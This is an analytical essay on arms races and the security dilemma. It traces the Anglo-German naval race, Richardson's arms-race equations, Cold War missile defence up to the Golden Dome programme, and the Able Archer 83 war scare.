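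Grey called the memorandum "most valuable" and sent it to the prime minister. Sir Charles Hardinge, the senior official at the Foreign Office, also gave a copy to his retired predecessor, Lord Sanderson, and was surprised when Sanderson defended Germany in a paper dated 21 February. Sanderson disputed some of the facts, arguing for example that Bismarck had personally opposed colonies and took up the cause only when he faced defeat in parliament. He also attributed Germany's manners to a different cause, its government's constant feeling of insecurity. The German Empire was only 35 years old and had powerful, discontented neighbours to the east and west.

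He also wrote that a foreigner who read the British press must picture the empire as "some huge giant sprawling over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", which screamed whenever anyone came near. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that Germany wanted a quarrel with Britain, though it might want better chances if one came. Wanting better chances is a security seeker's reason for building a fleet. He advised consulting Germany early, bargaining hard, and not giving it the impression that Britain would block it in every direction.

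Crowe wrote in the margins of Sanderson's paper that Britain had tried friendliness and Germany had "repeatedly pocketed the price" without becoming a friend. But he agreed with most of the last paragraph, and noted that he had said practically the same himself. Their advice was quite similar, but they disagreed over whether Germany was rude out of habit and calculation or out of insecurity, and neither could prove his view from the record. Hardinge decided to do nothing further with the paper.

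### The scare of 1909 and the Haldane mission

In November 1907 the German government published a bill to start four capital ships a year instead of three. The bill also cut a battleship's official life from 25 years to 20, so that ships would be replaced sooner. Meanwhile, Britain's new Liberal government was saving money on ships, partly to pay for social programmes.

| Capital ships ordered | Britain | Germany |
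|---|---|---|
| 1906–7 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–9 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |

Tirpitz wanted a programme that no later parliament could cut, and he assured the emperor that the bill looked "as small and harmless as possible." The British noticed that they had slowed their shipbuilding while Germany had not. By the end of 1908, Britain had ten ships of the new type built or under construction, and Germany had nine.

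In January 1909 Grey warned the German ambassador, Count Metternich, that Germany would have at least 13 dreadnoughts by 1912, and perhaps 17 or 21 if its shipyards worked at full capacity. British intelligence had reported that German yards were already building two ships from the next year's programme. Krupp, the arms manufacturer, was expanding, and the German government was buying unusual amounts of nickel, which was used in guns and armour.

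Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* concludes that the reports of early German shipbuilding were only partly right. The yards had collected materials early for two ships, but they began building only one of them, the *Oldenburg*, early, and only by a month. Tirpitz could have said so, but he chose to wait and see how many ships Britain would order. He also suspected that supporters in London of a bigger navy were staging the alarm. After a bitter public argument, the British government ordered eight ships.

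The forecast was too high. When war broke out in August 1914, Germany had completed 13 dreadnought battleships to Britain's 20, according to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*. Germany's four battlecruisers brought its total to 17, the middle figure Grey had given for 1912.

Some German leaders wanted a way out of the race. In December 1908, after Grey had hinted that Britain would order fewer ships if Germany slowed down, the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, proposed building three ships a year for six years instead of four a year for three years and two a year after that. Tirpitz rejected this as a "humiliation". Even if Tirpitz had agreed, Grey would have learned little about Germany's motives, because Germany would have ended up with as many ships, with a few of them built later, and an expansionist could easily have made the same offer.

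The last serious attempt at an agreement came in February 1912, when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany went to war. The British suspected that Germany wanted to be free to act against France, and offered only a promise not to join in an unprovoked attack. They wanted fewer German ships, but Germany was preparing another navy bill, which raised the planned fleet to 41 battleships. While Haldane was in Berlin, Winston Churchill, the head of the Admiralty, infuriated German newspapers by saying in a speech that the navy was a necessity to Britain but something of a luxury to Germany.

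According to 1914-1918-online, the naval talks had no chance of success. Tirpitz could veto any agreement that Germany's civilian leaders might have accepted, and the British wanted a cheaper way to keep a clear lead. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe such races mathematically. Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two countries, and d*x*/d*t* and d*y*/d*t* the speed at which they grow. Then

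d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The terms *ky* and *lx* stand for fear, since each country arms faster the more arms the other has. The terms *ax* and *by* stand for fatigue, the burden of one's own arms. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, which are negative if a country is content. Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think."

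The arms reach a stable balance if *ab* is greater than *kl*. Suppose the second country adds one ship and keeps it. The first country will eventually add *k*/*a* ships, at which point its fatigue offsets its new fear. The second country then adds *l*/*b* ships in response to each of those. Its one original ship has therefore led it to add (*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*) more, and the responses shrink with each round only if that product is less than one.

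For a stable case, let *k* and *l* be 1, *a* and *b* be 2, and both grievances be 10, with time in years. Each country's arms then settle at 10. If both start with none, they reach 6.3 after one year and 9.5 after three. If both start at 30, they drop to 17.4 after one year.

If fear outweighs fatigue, with *k* and *l* at 2 and *a* and *b* at 1, and both countries are content, with *g* and *h* at −10, the balance point is again 10 each, but it is unstable. If both countries start at 9, they disarm completely in a little over two years. If both start at 11, they reach 17 after two years, 30 after three and 158 after five. Neither side has a grievance, so the race comes entirely from fear. According to Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

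He also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals. That version always settles into a balance, whatever the numbers. Since arms races do happen, he concluded that rivalry alone could not explain them.

A balance that is stable when delays are ignored can also fail because governments react slowly. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) model both sides as responding to out-of-date figures. Beyond a certain delay, arms levels swing more and more widely above and below the balance point. They found that the longest delay that keeps the balance stable is only a third of an earlier estimate. By their formula, the stable example above stays stable only if both sides react within about six months. In 1909 the British were guessing what German yards would finish three years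 later.

Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938) redefined *x* as threats minus co-operation, so that trade between the two sides could offset some of their spending. Richardson assumed that the alliances were alike, with *k* equal to *l* and *a* equal to *b*. Under that assumption, the yearly rise in their combined spending should form a straight line when plotted against the total, and it did, almost exactly. The slope was about 0.73, and the rise reached zero at a total of about £195 million. Richardson took this as the amount of spending that goodwill between the alliances could offset. In 1909 they spent £199 million.

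| £ million | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Excess over 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 4 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 10 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 20 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 44 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 94 |

The excess roughly doubled every year, as the runaway version of the equations predicts. Richardson found the fit hard to believe. He concluded, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), that foreign policy in those years had "a rather machine-like quality."

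The fit is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only four points. It also does not test the naval race, since Britain is not among the countries it covers. Adding the alliances' spending together hides which countries were responding to which. German spending hardly changed from 1909 to 1911, while French and Russian spending rose.

A more general problem is that quite different causes can produce the same line, as Smith (2020) explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. If neither alliance had paid any attention to the other, and each had increased its spending at the same rate for its own reasons, such as pressure from arms manufacturers, the total would have followed the same line. Later estimates also change with details such as the exchange rate used, and Smith reports that most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of this type. In the tests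 described in *Arms Race Modeling*, the two sides' spending was independent in most of twelve supposed arms races.

The naval race shows signs of both domestic planning and reaction to the rival. Germany's naval laws fixed its building rate years ahead and required old ships to be replaced automatically, whatever Britain did. But Tirpitz did speed up building in response to the *Dreadnought*, and Britain's jump from two ships to eight was plainly a reaction to Germany, even if party politics and newspapers made it larger.

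### Was it a spiral?

In the pure spiral model, both sides want only security, but Tirpitz wanted a fleet that could force Britain to make room for a larger German empire. So the British were right that the fleet was aimed at them, although in 1909 they overestimated how fast Germany was building it. An inspection of the German yards that year would have corrected the mistake and might have saved Britain the cost of a few ships, but it would not have given Britain a reason to trust Tirpitz.

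Even so, part of the spiral model fits the naval race. Metternich reported from London that the fleet was turning Britain against Germany, and Tirpitz replied that the real cause was commercial rivalry. His reply shows the same failure of empathy that Jervis saw in Acheson's remarks about NATO. Tirpitz expected pressure to make Britain come to an agreement with Germany, but Britain instead settled its old disputes with France and Russia and built more ships than Germany did.

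Britain won the naval race by standing firm, as the deterrence model advises. According to 1914-1918-online, it had won almost as soon as the race started, and from 1912 Bethmann gave the army priority. The race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but it left the two countries hostile to each other, and the prospect of losing Germany's place as a world power made its leaders readier to take risks that July. Military Strategy Magazine questions whether arms races had a momentum of their own before 1914, and attributes the competition to the great powers' strategies of deterrence and coercion.

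Cases like this one led the political scientist Randall Schweller to question the idea of the security dilemma. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), he argued that if all states wanted only to be safe, and knew this about each other, they would have nothing to fear and no reason to arm. On this view, arms races come from states that really do want to expand, and scholars who explain them by mutual fear overlook the aggressor.

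Defensive realists, who believe that states can often make themselves safe through restraint, reply that a security dilemma requires only the possibility that a state is expansionist. Glaser makes this argument, and Baliga and Sjöström's game supports it, because a tiny share of aggressive types in the game can lead everyone to arm. Schweller's point about evidence still stands, because governments usually have some reason to suspect a rival. The facts of the naval race support him, since Britain feared an expansionist rival and had one, but they do not show that every arms race involves one.

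John Mearsheimer objects in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state can never be certain of another's intentions, which may change, and that nobody will rescue a state that guesses wrong. He concludes that the sensible response is to gain as much power as possible at rivals' expense. On this view, two states can compete without either being an aggressor or making a mistake. Crowe's reasoning starts from much the same premises, although he did not want Britain to hold Germany down.

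Defensive realists agree that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions, but not that they should therefore compete for power. A state can reduce the uncertainty with signals that a hostile one would be unwilling to send. Competing is also risky, because rivals respond. Germany's fleet is one of their best examples, since it helped to unite Britain, France and Russia against Germany. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) blames such self-defeating policies on bargains between domestic interest groups, including the navy and heavy industry. Mearsheimer answers that Germany came close to winning the First World War, so its bid for power was not foolish. That argument justifies the German army better than the battle fleet, which spent most of the war in port.

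For restraint to work, the other side's leaders must also be willing to respond. Britain ordered only two capital ships for 1908–9, but Germany still ordered four. In December 1908, Grey hinted at a smaller British programme if Germany slowed down. Bülow was willing, but Tirpitz was not, and the emperor had already refused in August to limit German building.

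## Missile defence, from the 1960s to Golden Dome

For sixty years, Soviet, American and more recently Chinese officials have treated one another's defences against nuclear missiles as a threat. They have a reasonable argument for doing so, although the threat is less obvious than the one Tirpitz's battleships posed to the British, because missile defences cannot attack anything.

### Why a shield can look like a sword

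Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops 80% of incoming warheads. If the other launches all its warheads, 200 get through and the shielded country is still ruined. But suppose the shielded country strikes first and destroys 90% of its rival's arsenal on the ground. The rival can fire back with only 100 warheads, and 20 get through. Twenty would still be horrific, but a reckless government might accept that, and the rival can't be sure it isn't facing one.

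The shield therefore helps a country most if it strikes first. This advantage is larger with real shields, because they have a limited number of interceptors and a large attack uses them up. The last column assumes a shield that can stop at most 90 warheads.

| | Warheads launched | Land despite an 80% shield | Land despite a shield that stops 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack on the shielded country | 1,000 | 200 | 910 |
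| Reply by a country already struck | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The unshielded country also gains a reason to shoot first, since 200 of its warheads would land if it fired at once, compared with 20 if it waited to be attacked. To land 100 after a first strike, it now needs 500 surviving warheads, which means an arsenal of 5,000 if the strike still destroys nine in ten. It could instead hide its missiles at sea or build weapons that go around the shield. Most of these responses leave the shielded country facing a more dangerous rival than before.

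How threatening a missile shield looks to a rival depends largely on what it covers. A shield over a country's own missile silos protects its ability to hit back, so a rival that plans no attack has little to fear from it. A shield over cities protects the people whom the rival's retaliation would threaten, which can weaken the rival's deterrent. Many strategists of the 1960s therefore reached the counterintuitive conclusion that defending weapons was safer than defending people.

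### The shield around Moscow

Around 1960 American spy planes photographed a large radar at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test site in Central Asia. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1961 of interceptors that could "hit a fly in outer space", and a Moscow parade in 1964 included a huge canister that supposedly held one. By then the Soviets were building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around the capital. George Kistiakowsky, who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that pessimistic American analysts concluded Soviet defences would be impenetrable within a few years. But construction around Moscow slowed in 1967. The Soviets abandoned another suspicious site, near Leningrad, and the evidence suggested that it had been meant only to stop aircraft.

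In 1964 the United States authorised missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, known as MIRVs. The Pentagon argued that they would overwhelm Soviet missile defences and so keep retaliation certain. But one such missile can also destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which makes a disarming first strike easier. The Americans deployed the first MIRVs in 1970 and the Soviets followed in 1974. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

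In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, the American Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, called this process the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" and said that a heavy American shield would lead the Soviets to build enough missiles to cancel it. The U.S. Department of Defense released the speech as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). Inside the government, he had estimated that if the United States built a $10 billion shield and the Soviets did nothing, an American first strike would leave 70 million Soviets and 15 million Americans dead. He argued that the Soviets would have to respond, and that the Americans would then have to expand both their shield and their missiles.

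McNamara did not think the Soviets were seeking the ability to disarm the United States. But he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because America would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever the Soviets intended (McNamara 1967, *Mutual Deterrence*, a partial text of the speech). He added that security required planners to assume the worst plausible case. Crowe had made much the same point about intentions when he discussed the German fleet in 1907.

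His own figures suggest that the Americans could have waited. He said 400 warheads would destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. If all of those had survived to be launched, a Soviet defence that stopped 80% would have let more than 440 through, and the system around Moscow was far less effective than that.

After warning against a heavy shield, McNamara announced a light one against China. His reasons were partly domestic. An official U.S. State Department history names the Joint Chiefs of Staff as the main promoters of missile defence, and Kistiakowsky thought McNamara was trying to find a middle way between them and the sceptics. President Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow (1967) noted in a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that the system would also protect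 American missiles from a Soviet attack "to a significant degree". Many Pentagon officials welcomed it as the cornerstone of a much bigger system, so a Soviet analyst who suspected the same would have shared their view.

Residents objected when the plan put interceptors near large American cities, and the Nixon administration cancelled it in early 1969. The administration then proposed installing the same equipment, without major technical changes, next to missile silos to defend against the Soviet Union. The Senate approved this by one vote. Within two years, the enemy and the thing to be protected had both changed but the hardware had not, which is hard to explain as a reaction to anything the Soviet Union did.

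The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences for thirty years. Both countries gave up nationwide defences and agreed to have at most two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. They cut this to one site in 1974. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow, and the Americans built one beside missile silos in North Dakota and shut it within months. Both also promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, so each could count the other's silos, whereas the British could not count the ships in German yards in 1909.

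The treaty also removed the official reason for MIRVs, but the Americans kept installing them until the mid-1970s. A senior Pentagon official, John Foster, had told senators in 1968 that MIRVs could be used against Soviet missiles. Fear of the missile defences around Moscow probably does more to explain why the programme began than why it continued.

### Wohlstetter's count

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) tested an assumption behind the action-reaction theory, that Americans always overestimated Soviet forces and then armed against imagined threats. He took all 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the Secretary of Defense's annual statements from 1962 on, each with a high and a low figure, and compared them with what the Soviets had deployed by mid-1972.

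| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 51 |
| Middle of the range was too high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Even the high figure was too low | 9 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 42 |
| Middle of the range, as a share of the real number | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% | |

Most of the missiles counted in the Secretary's forecasts already existed or were under construction at the time. Counting only missiles begun after each forecast, the Soviets built on average three times as many ICBMs and twice as many submarine missiles as the middle forecast. The 51 forecasts cover the same few years and repeat largely the same mistake, so they aren't independent tests, but they are enough to refute the claim that Americans invariably overestimated.

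Wohlstetter traced the error to two causes. Officials were embarrassed at having predicted a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour in the late 1950s that never appeared, and they overcorrected. They also assumed the Soviets agreed that a couple of hundred missiles was enough to deter. In 1965 McNamara said there was no indication that the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's. By 1972 the Soviets had built or begun about 1,600 silos, compared with the 1,000 Minuteman launchers McNamara had listed in 1967. This fits the deterrence model better than the spiral model, because the Soviets overtook the Americans after the Americans had stopped adding launchers.

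Kistiakowsky, who attacked Wohlstetter by name, claimed that Soviet forces had rarely exceeded the US government's worst-case estimates. His claim does not match the table's figures for missiles, and he conceded that American intelligence had underestimated the number of Soviet silos for several years. But most of his examples concern missile defences, which Wohlstetter did not count. In the 1960s the Americans underestimated Soviet missiles and overestimated Soviet defences, and each man generalised from the kind of weapon he had studied. Kistiakowsky guessed that the Soviets had built so many silos because of their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the growing number and accuracy of American warheads.

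Wohlstetter objects in his second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), that overestimating a threat need not lead a government to arm, because it may decide that answering the threat is hopeless. McNamara, for example, refused to build a heavy missile shield because he expected the Soviets to overwhelm it. Wohlstetter is right that this was inaction, but it is also the result McNamara wanted from his theory, since he held back because he foresaw the Soviet reaction.

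American spending on strategic forces had also fallen steeply since 1961, and Wohlstetter asked how a country that was spending less could be in an arms race. Spending is a poor measure here, because the United States roughly doubled the warheads on its land-based missiles in the early 1970s without adding missiles.

Wohlstetter also thought it perverse to regard weapons aimed at cities as safe and defences of cities as dangerous. He pointed out that nobody had ever suggested that ordinary armies should avoid an arms race by aiming only at villages. The arithmetic of missile shields explains why strategists reached that view, though it remains an uncomfortable one.

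### From Reagan to Putin's new weapons

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed Star Wars, was to include weapons in space. Reagan admitted in the same speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like an aggressive policy. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied within days that America was trying to disarm the Soviet Union. Reagan later offered to share the technology, but nothing bound him to do so. Mikhail Gorbachev answered at their 1986 summit that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

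The United States never built Reagan's shield. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the country would leave the ABM Treaty, saying it had to protect itself from terrorists and rogue states, and it left in June 2002. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The United States later installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

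In 2010 Russia and the United States signed New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its preamble says that the defences existing at the time did not undermine either side's offensive forces. In March 2018 Putin unveiled new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered torpedo and a gliding warhead that manoeuvres on its way down, and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

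Russia could hardly have feared the 44 American interceptors themselves. If it takes four to be fairly sure of stopping one warhead, 44 could stop 11. Even if Russia lost nine-tenths of its 1,550 warheads, it would have 155 left, and 144 would get through. Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that rivals react to what a defence might become as well as to what it can do now. The Americans had reacted the same way to Moscow's missile defences in the 1960s.

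The weapons are mixed evidence of how much Russia feared a future missile shield. A torpedo that crosses an ocean is an expensive way to deliver a warhead, and its main advantage is that missile defences cannot stop it, so Russian leaders probably did take a future shield seriously. But the gliding warhead grew out of Soviet research from the 1980s, long before Bush left the treaty. New kinds of weapons also let Russia add to its forces without openly breaking the New START limits.

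### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missile attacks of every kind "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". His order goes much further than Bush's system, which was meant for rogue states, because it also covers Russia and China. Lamb and Grego point out that it also calls for ways to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch. The arithmetic shows the danger of combining that ability with a shield.

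The general in charge, Michael Guetlein, has since described something smaller. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he said in September 2026 that the priority was defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". Decapitation means a surprise attack on the leaders who would order retaliation. Defending those leaders, like defending missile silos, takes little away from a rival that plans no such attack. The first stage, due in 2028, would mostly link up existing defences, and the second, due in 2035, would use newer technologies such as directed energy.

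The intent behind the interceptors in orbit is harder to judge. They are meant to hit missiles in the first minutes of flight, which Lamb and Grego argue would leave so little time for decisions that crises would become faster, more automated and more prone to error. The CBO, Congress's budget office, estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with the space-based interceptors taking 60% of that. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the CBO assumed 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, enough to stop about ten ICBMs launched almost together. At that ratio, each extra missile in a salvo would require 780 more satellites, or about $17 billion every five years, since the satellites wear out. A missile costs far less, so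 a rival could overwhelm this layer cheaply. The CBO concluded that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm the whole system, and that the system's strategic effects were unclear because they depended on how rivals perceived it.

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and singled out the idea of destroying missiles before launch. China's foreign ministry said the plan had a strong offensive character and risked turning space into a battlefield. The Kremlin's spokesman at first called it America's sovereign business, but by August 2026 Russia was warning of a catastrophic arms race in space, as the state outlet Sputnik Brasil reported in *Cúpula Dourada dos EUA ameaça a estabilidade global* (2026).

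It is too early to see much of a response to Golden Dome in Russian and Chinese weapons. Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo in October 2025, but he had unveiled both seven years earlier. China's build-up also began before Golden Dome, and satellite pictures had revealed hundreds of new Chinese silos by 2021. In *Risks of Racing* (2026), Tiedens found that the two governments' sense of threat does not depend much on an American and allied nuclear build-up, because of domestic factors and long-standing distrust. If the same is true of missile defence, Golden Dome will provoke Russia and China less than its critics fear, and giving it up would reassure them less than those critics hope.

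The clearest link between the shield and Russian arms comes from the last months of New START. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same, and warned that American interceptors in space could undo this. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Russia can now legally put more warheads on the missiles it already has, which is the quickest way to overwhelm a shield. Putin's offer may have been sincere, or it may have been an easy way to slow an American programme. Russia would have made the offer whether it was afraid or merely competing, so the offer is not evidence for either motive.

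Most of Golden Dome has not yet been built. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the programme has committed all of the nearly $25 billion it received for 2026 and aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for the space interceptors, and flight tests are due in 2027. The Pentagon asked for another $17.1 billion through a special budget procedure. Senate appropriators offered $9.4 billion through the ordinary procedure and demanded an independent cost estimate.

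If Guetlein's account of the programme is accurate, the United States could agree to limit the number of interceptors in orbit and lose very little. A government that wanted the shield in Trump's order could not agree to such a limit, so accepting one would show Russia and China, as assurances cannot, that the United States is not seeking that shield. The Pentagon has instead kept the design secret and refused even the CBO's requests for a briefing.

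## Able Archer 83 and Gorbachev's troop cuts

The Soviet Union and the United States each misjudged the other during the 1980s. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear war that it had no intention of starting, and Soviet air units in East Germany loaded their aircraft with weapons. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe, and a new American administration spent months wondering whether it was a trick.

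### An exercise and a list of signs

Able Archer 83 was one of a yearly series of exercises in which NATO headquarters practised authorising the use of nuclear weapons. In the script, the Soviet army crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons, NATO answered with nuclear strikes on eastern European cities, and an all-out attack followed. Staff officers played out the nuclear part from 7 to 11 November by exchanging messages. The White House kept President Reagan, his vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to show Moscow that it was only a rehearsal.

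The 1983 version had some new features. According to a British intelligence report reproduced by the National Security Archive (2025), NATO had changed its message formats, and its forces now simulated the move from normal readiness to general alert instead of starting at general alert. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, add that some crews taxied aircraft out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Earlier in that autumn's exercises, American transport planes had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe in radio silence. A government using an exercise to hide an attack might have done the same things, and Soviet leaders had themselves used exercises as cover when they sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

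The Soviets also had recent reasons for suspicion. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, believed could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. A missile from America took thirty. In the spring, US Navy aircraft had flown a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Pacific. According to an official American history quoted by the National Security Archive (2018), earlier flights towards Soviet airspace "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did."

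In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations abroad a list of things to find out, such as how much blood the blood banks held, what church leaders were doing and where ministers would shelter. The list grew, and the full version had 292 signs. The Wilson Center's *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (1984) is a translation of a version that covers politics and the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, one place to watch was the White House parking lot. Other signs were officials leaving dinners abruptly, museums closing to move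 their treasures, and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. KGB officers in London had to count lit windows at night and watch for changes in the price of blood, although the Nuclear Museum points out that British blood donors were unpaid.

A warning sign is useful only if it is much more common before an attack than at other times, and most of the signs Soviet intelligence watched for were not. In late October 1983, American bases tightened their security because a bomber had killed US marines in Beirut. Coded traffic between Washington and London increased because the United States had just invaded Grenada, a former British colony. Soviet intelligence regarded both changes as possible preparations for a strike.

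A long list of signs makes false alarms more likely. If each of the 292 signs had a 1% chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight for some innocent reason, independently of the others, a watcher would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one and would see three on average. Real signs also come in clusters, because any crisis fills the car parks and keeps the lights on, so ten together may be hardly more informative than one. Even on the generous assumption that a cluster is nine times as likely before an attack as at other times, seeing a cluster would raise the chance of an attack in a given fortnight only from 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000.

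Reporting rules added to the bias because KGB stations had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it, without telling Moscow of their doubts. The American advisory board that later studied the episode described a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. A few of the signs, such as activity at missile depots, could have given real warning, but officers were also told to watch for weaker signs involving blood banks and bishops.

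### How frightened was Moscow?

The best evidence of alarm comes from Soviet airfields. On 2 November the Soviet air force put its fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on heightened alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, described this in a January 1989 memorandum, reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He calculated that if the order applied throughout the force, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready to take off within thirty minutes. One squadron asked to leave off a jamming device because of an unexpected weight problem, and his analysts guessed that the squadron was carrying real weapons it had never loaded before. According to a later intercept, the Soviet 4th Air Army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

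Perroots's commander asked whether American forces should raise their own alert. Perroots, who knew only part of the situation, advised him to wait. Years later he wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised had he known the rest. American units were already simulating a high alert for the exercise, and according to Perroots, Soviet analysts expected a real attack to begin from that level. Adding a real alert would have given them their strongest evidence yet of an attack.

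In 1984 the CIA and the other American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not think war was imminent and that the talk of war was propaganda. They reasoned that Moscow would have alerted more than selected air units if it had expected an attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, disagreed in a secret 1990 report, declassified in 2015. After more than 75 interviews, the board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it thought the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". It complained that the analysts had never worked out what precautions a frightened Soviet Union would have taken, so they could not know whether the alert matched them. It also accused them of assuming that the Kremlin must know, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war. Acheson had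 made the same assumption about NATO in 1949.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles makes the main case against a war scare, using archives from the former Soviet bloc. East German officers knew the script beforehand, and wrote that its nuclear ending came from the aims of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. The Czechoslovak military report covered Able Archer in barely more than a page. Soviet officers listened to the signal NATO sent every hour to test its nuclear command circuits, and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, which would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike, met on 15 and 24 November and talked mostly about domestic affairs. By contrast, it had held an emergency meeting in September, the day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

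Miles also traces most accounts of the scare to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram in the archives. According to Perroots, Gordievsky knew nothing of the alert at the Soviet airfields, so his story and the intercepts do not confirm each other. He had not believed in the threat himself, and he later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take RYaN seriously.

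Both sides of the debate often cite the same evidence. In 1981 Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start it. The National Security Archive, which has spent years getting documents on the scare released, finds the remark ominous, while Miles finds it reassuring. Miles's reading is stronger, because Andropov added that the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. General Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces said that his units went on combat alert during the exercise, but also that commanders knew NATO was not planning a strike.

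Miles is less convincing about RYaN. He shows that in October 1983 it was still a research project, with its list of warning signs in dispute and its computers unproven. But KGB stations had been under orders to report since February, and their reports could frighten Moscow without a computer. Soviet generals who later denied any fear may not have wanted to admit to it, and the KGB's archives in Moscow remain largely closed. Miles's evidence is strongest on whether Soviet leaders expected an attack that week. He reports that the air alert ended on 9 November, the day the script turned nuclear, while the advisory board recorded that ordinary flights stopped until the 10th. Both dates fall before the exercise ended, and a government that expected an attack would have stayed on guard until then.

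Even the National Security Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. The disagreement is now mostly about a vaguer fear. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, may have come closest to describing it in January 1984, when he thought Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate war but were very nervous about how the military balance would look in five or ten years. A CIA text that the Archive published in 2025 leaves open how far the scare was real and how far parts of the Soviet state used it for their own ends. In 2025 the State Department also removed the Perroots memorandum, which it had printed in 2021, from its official history.

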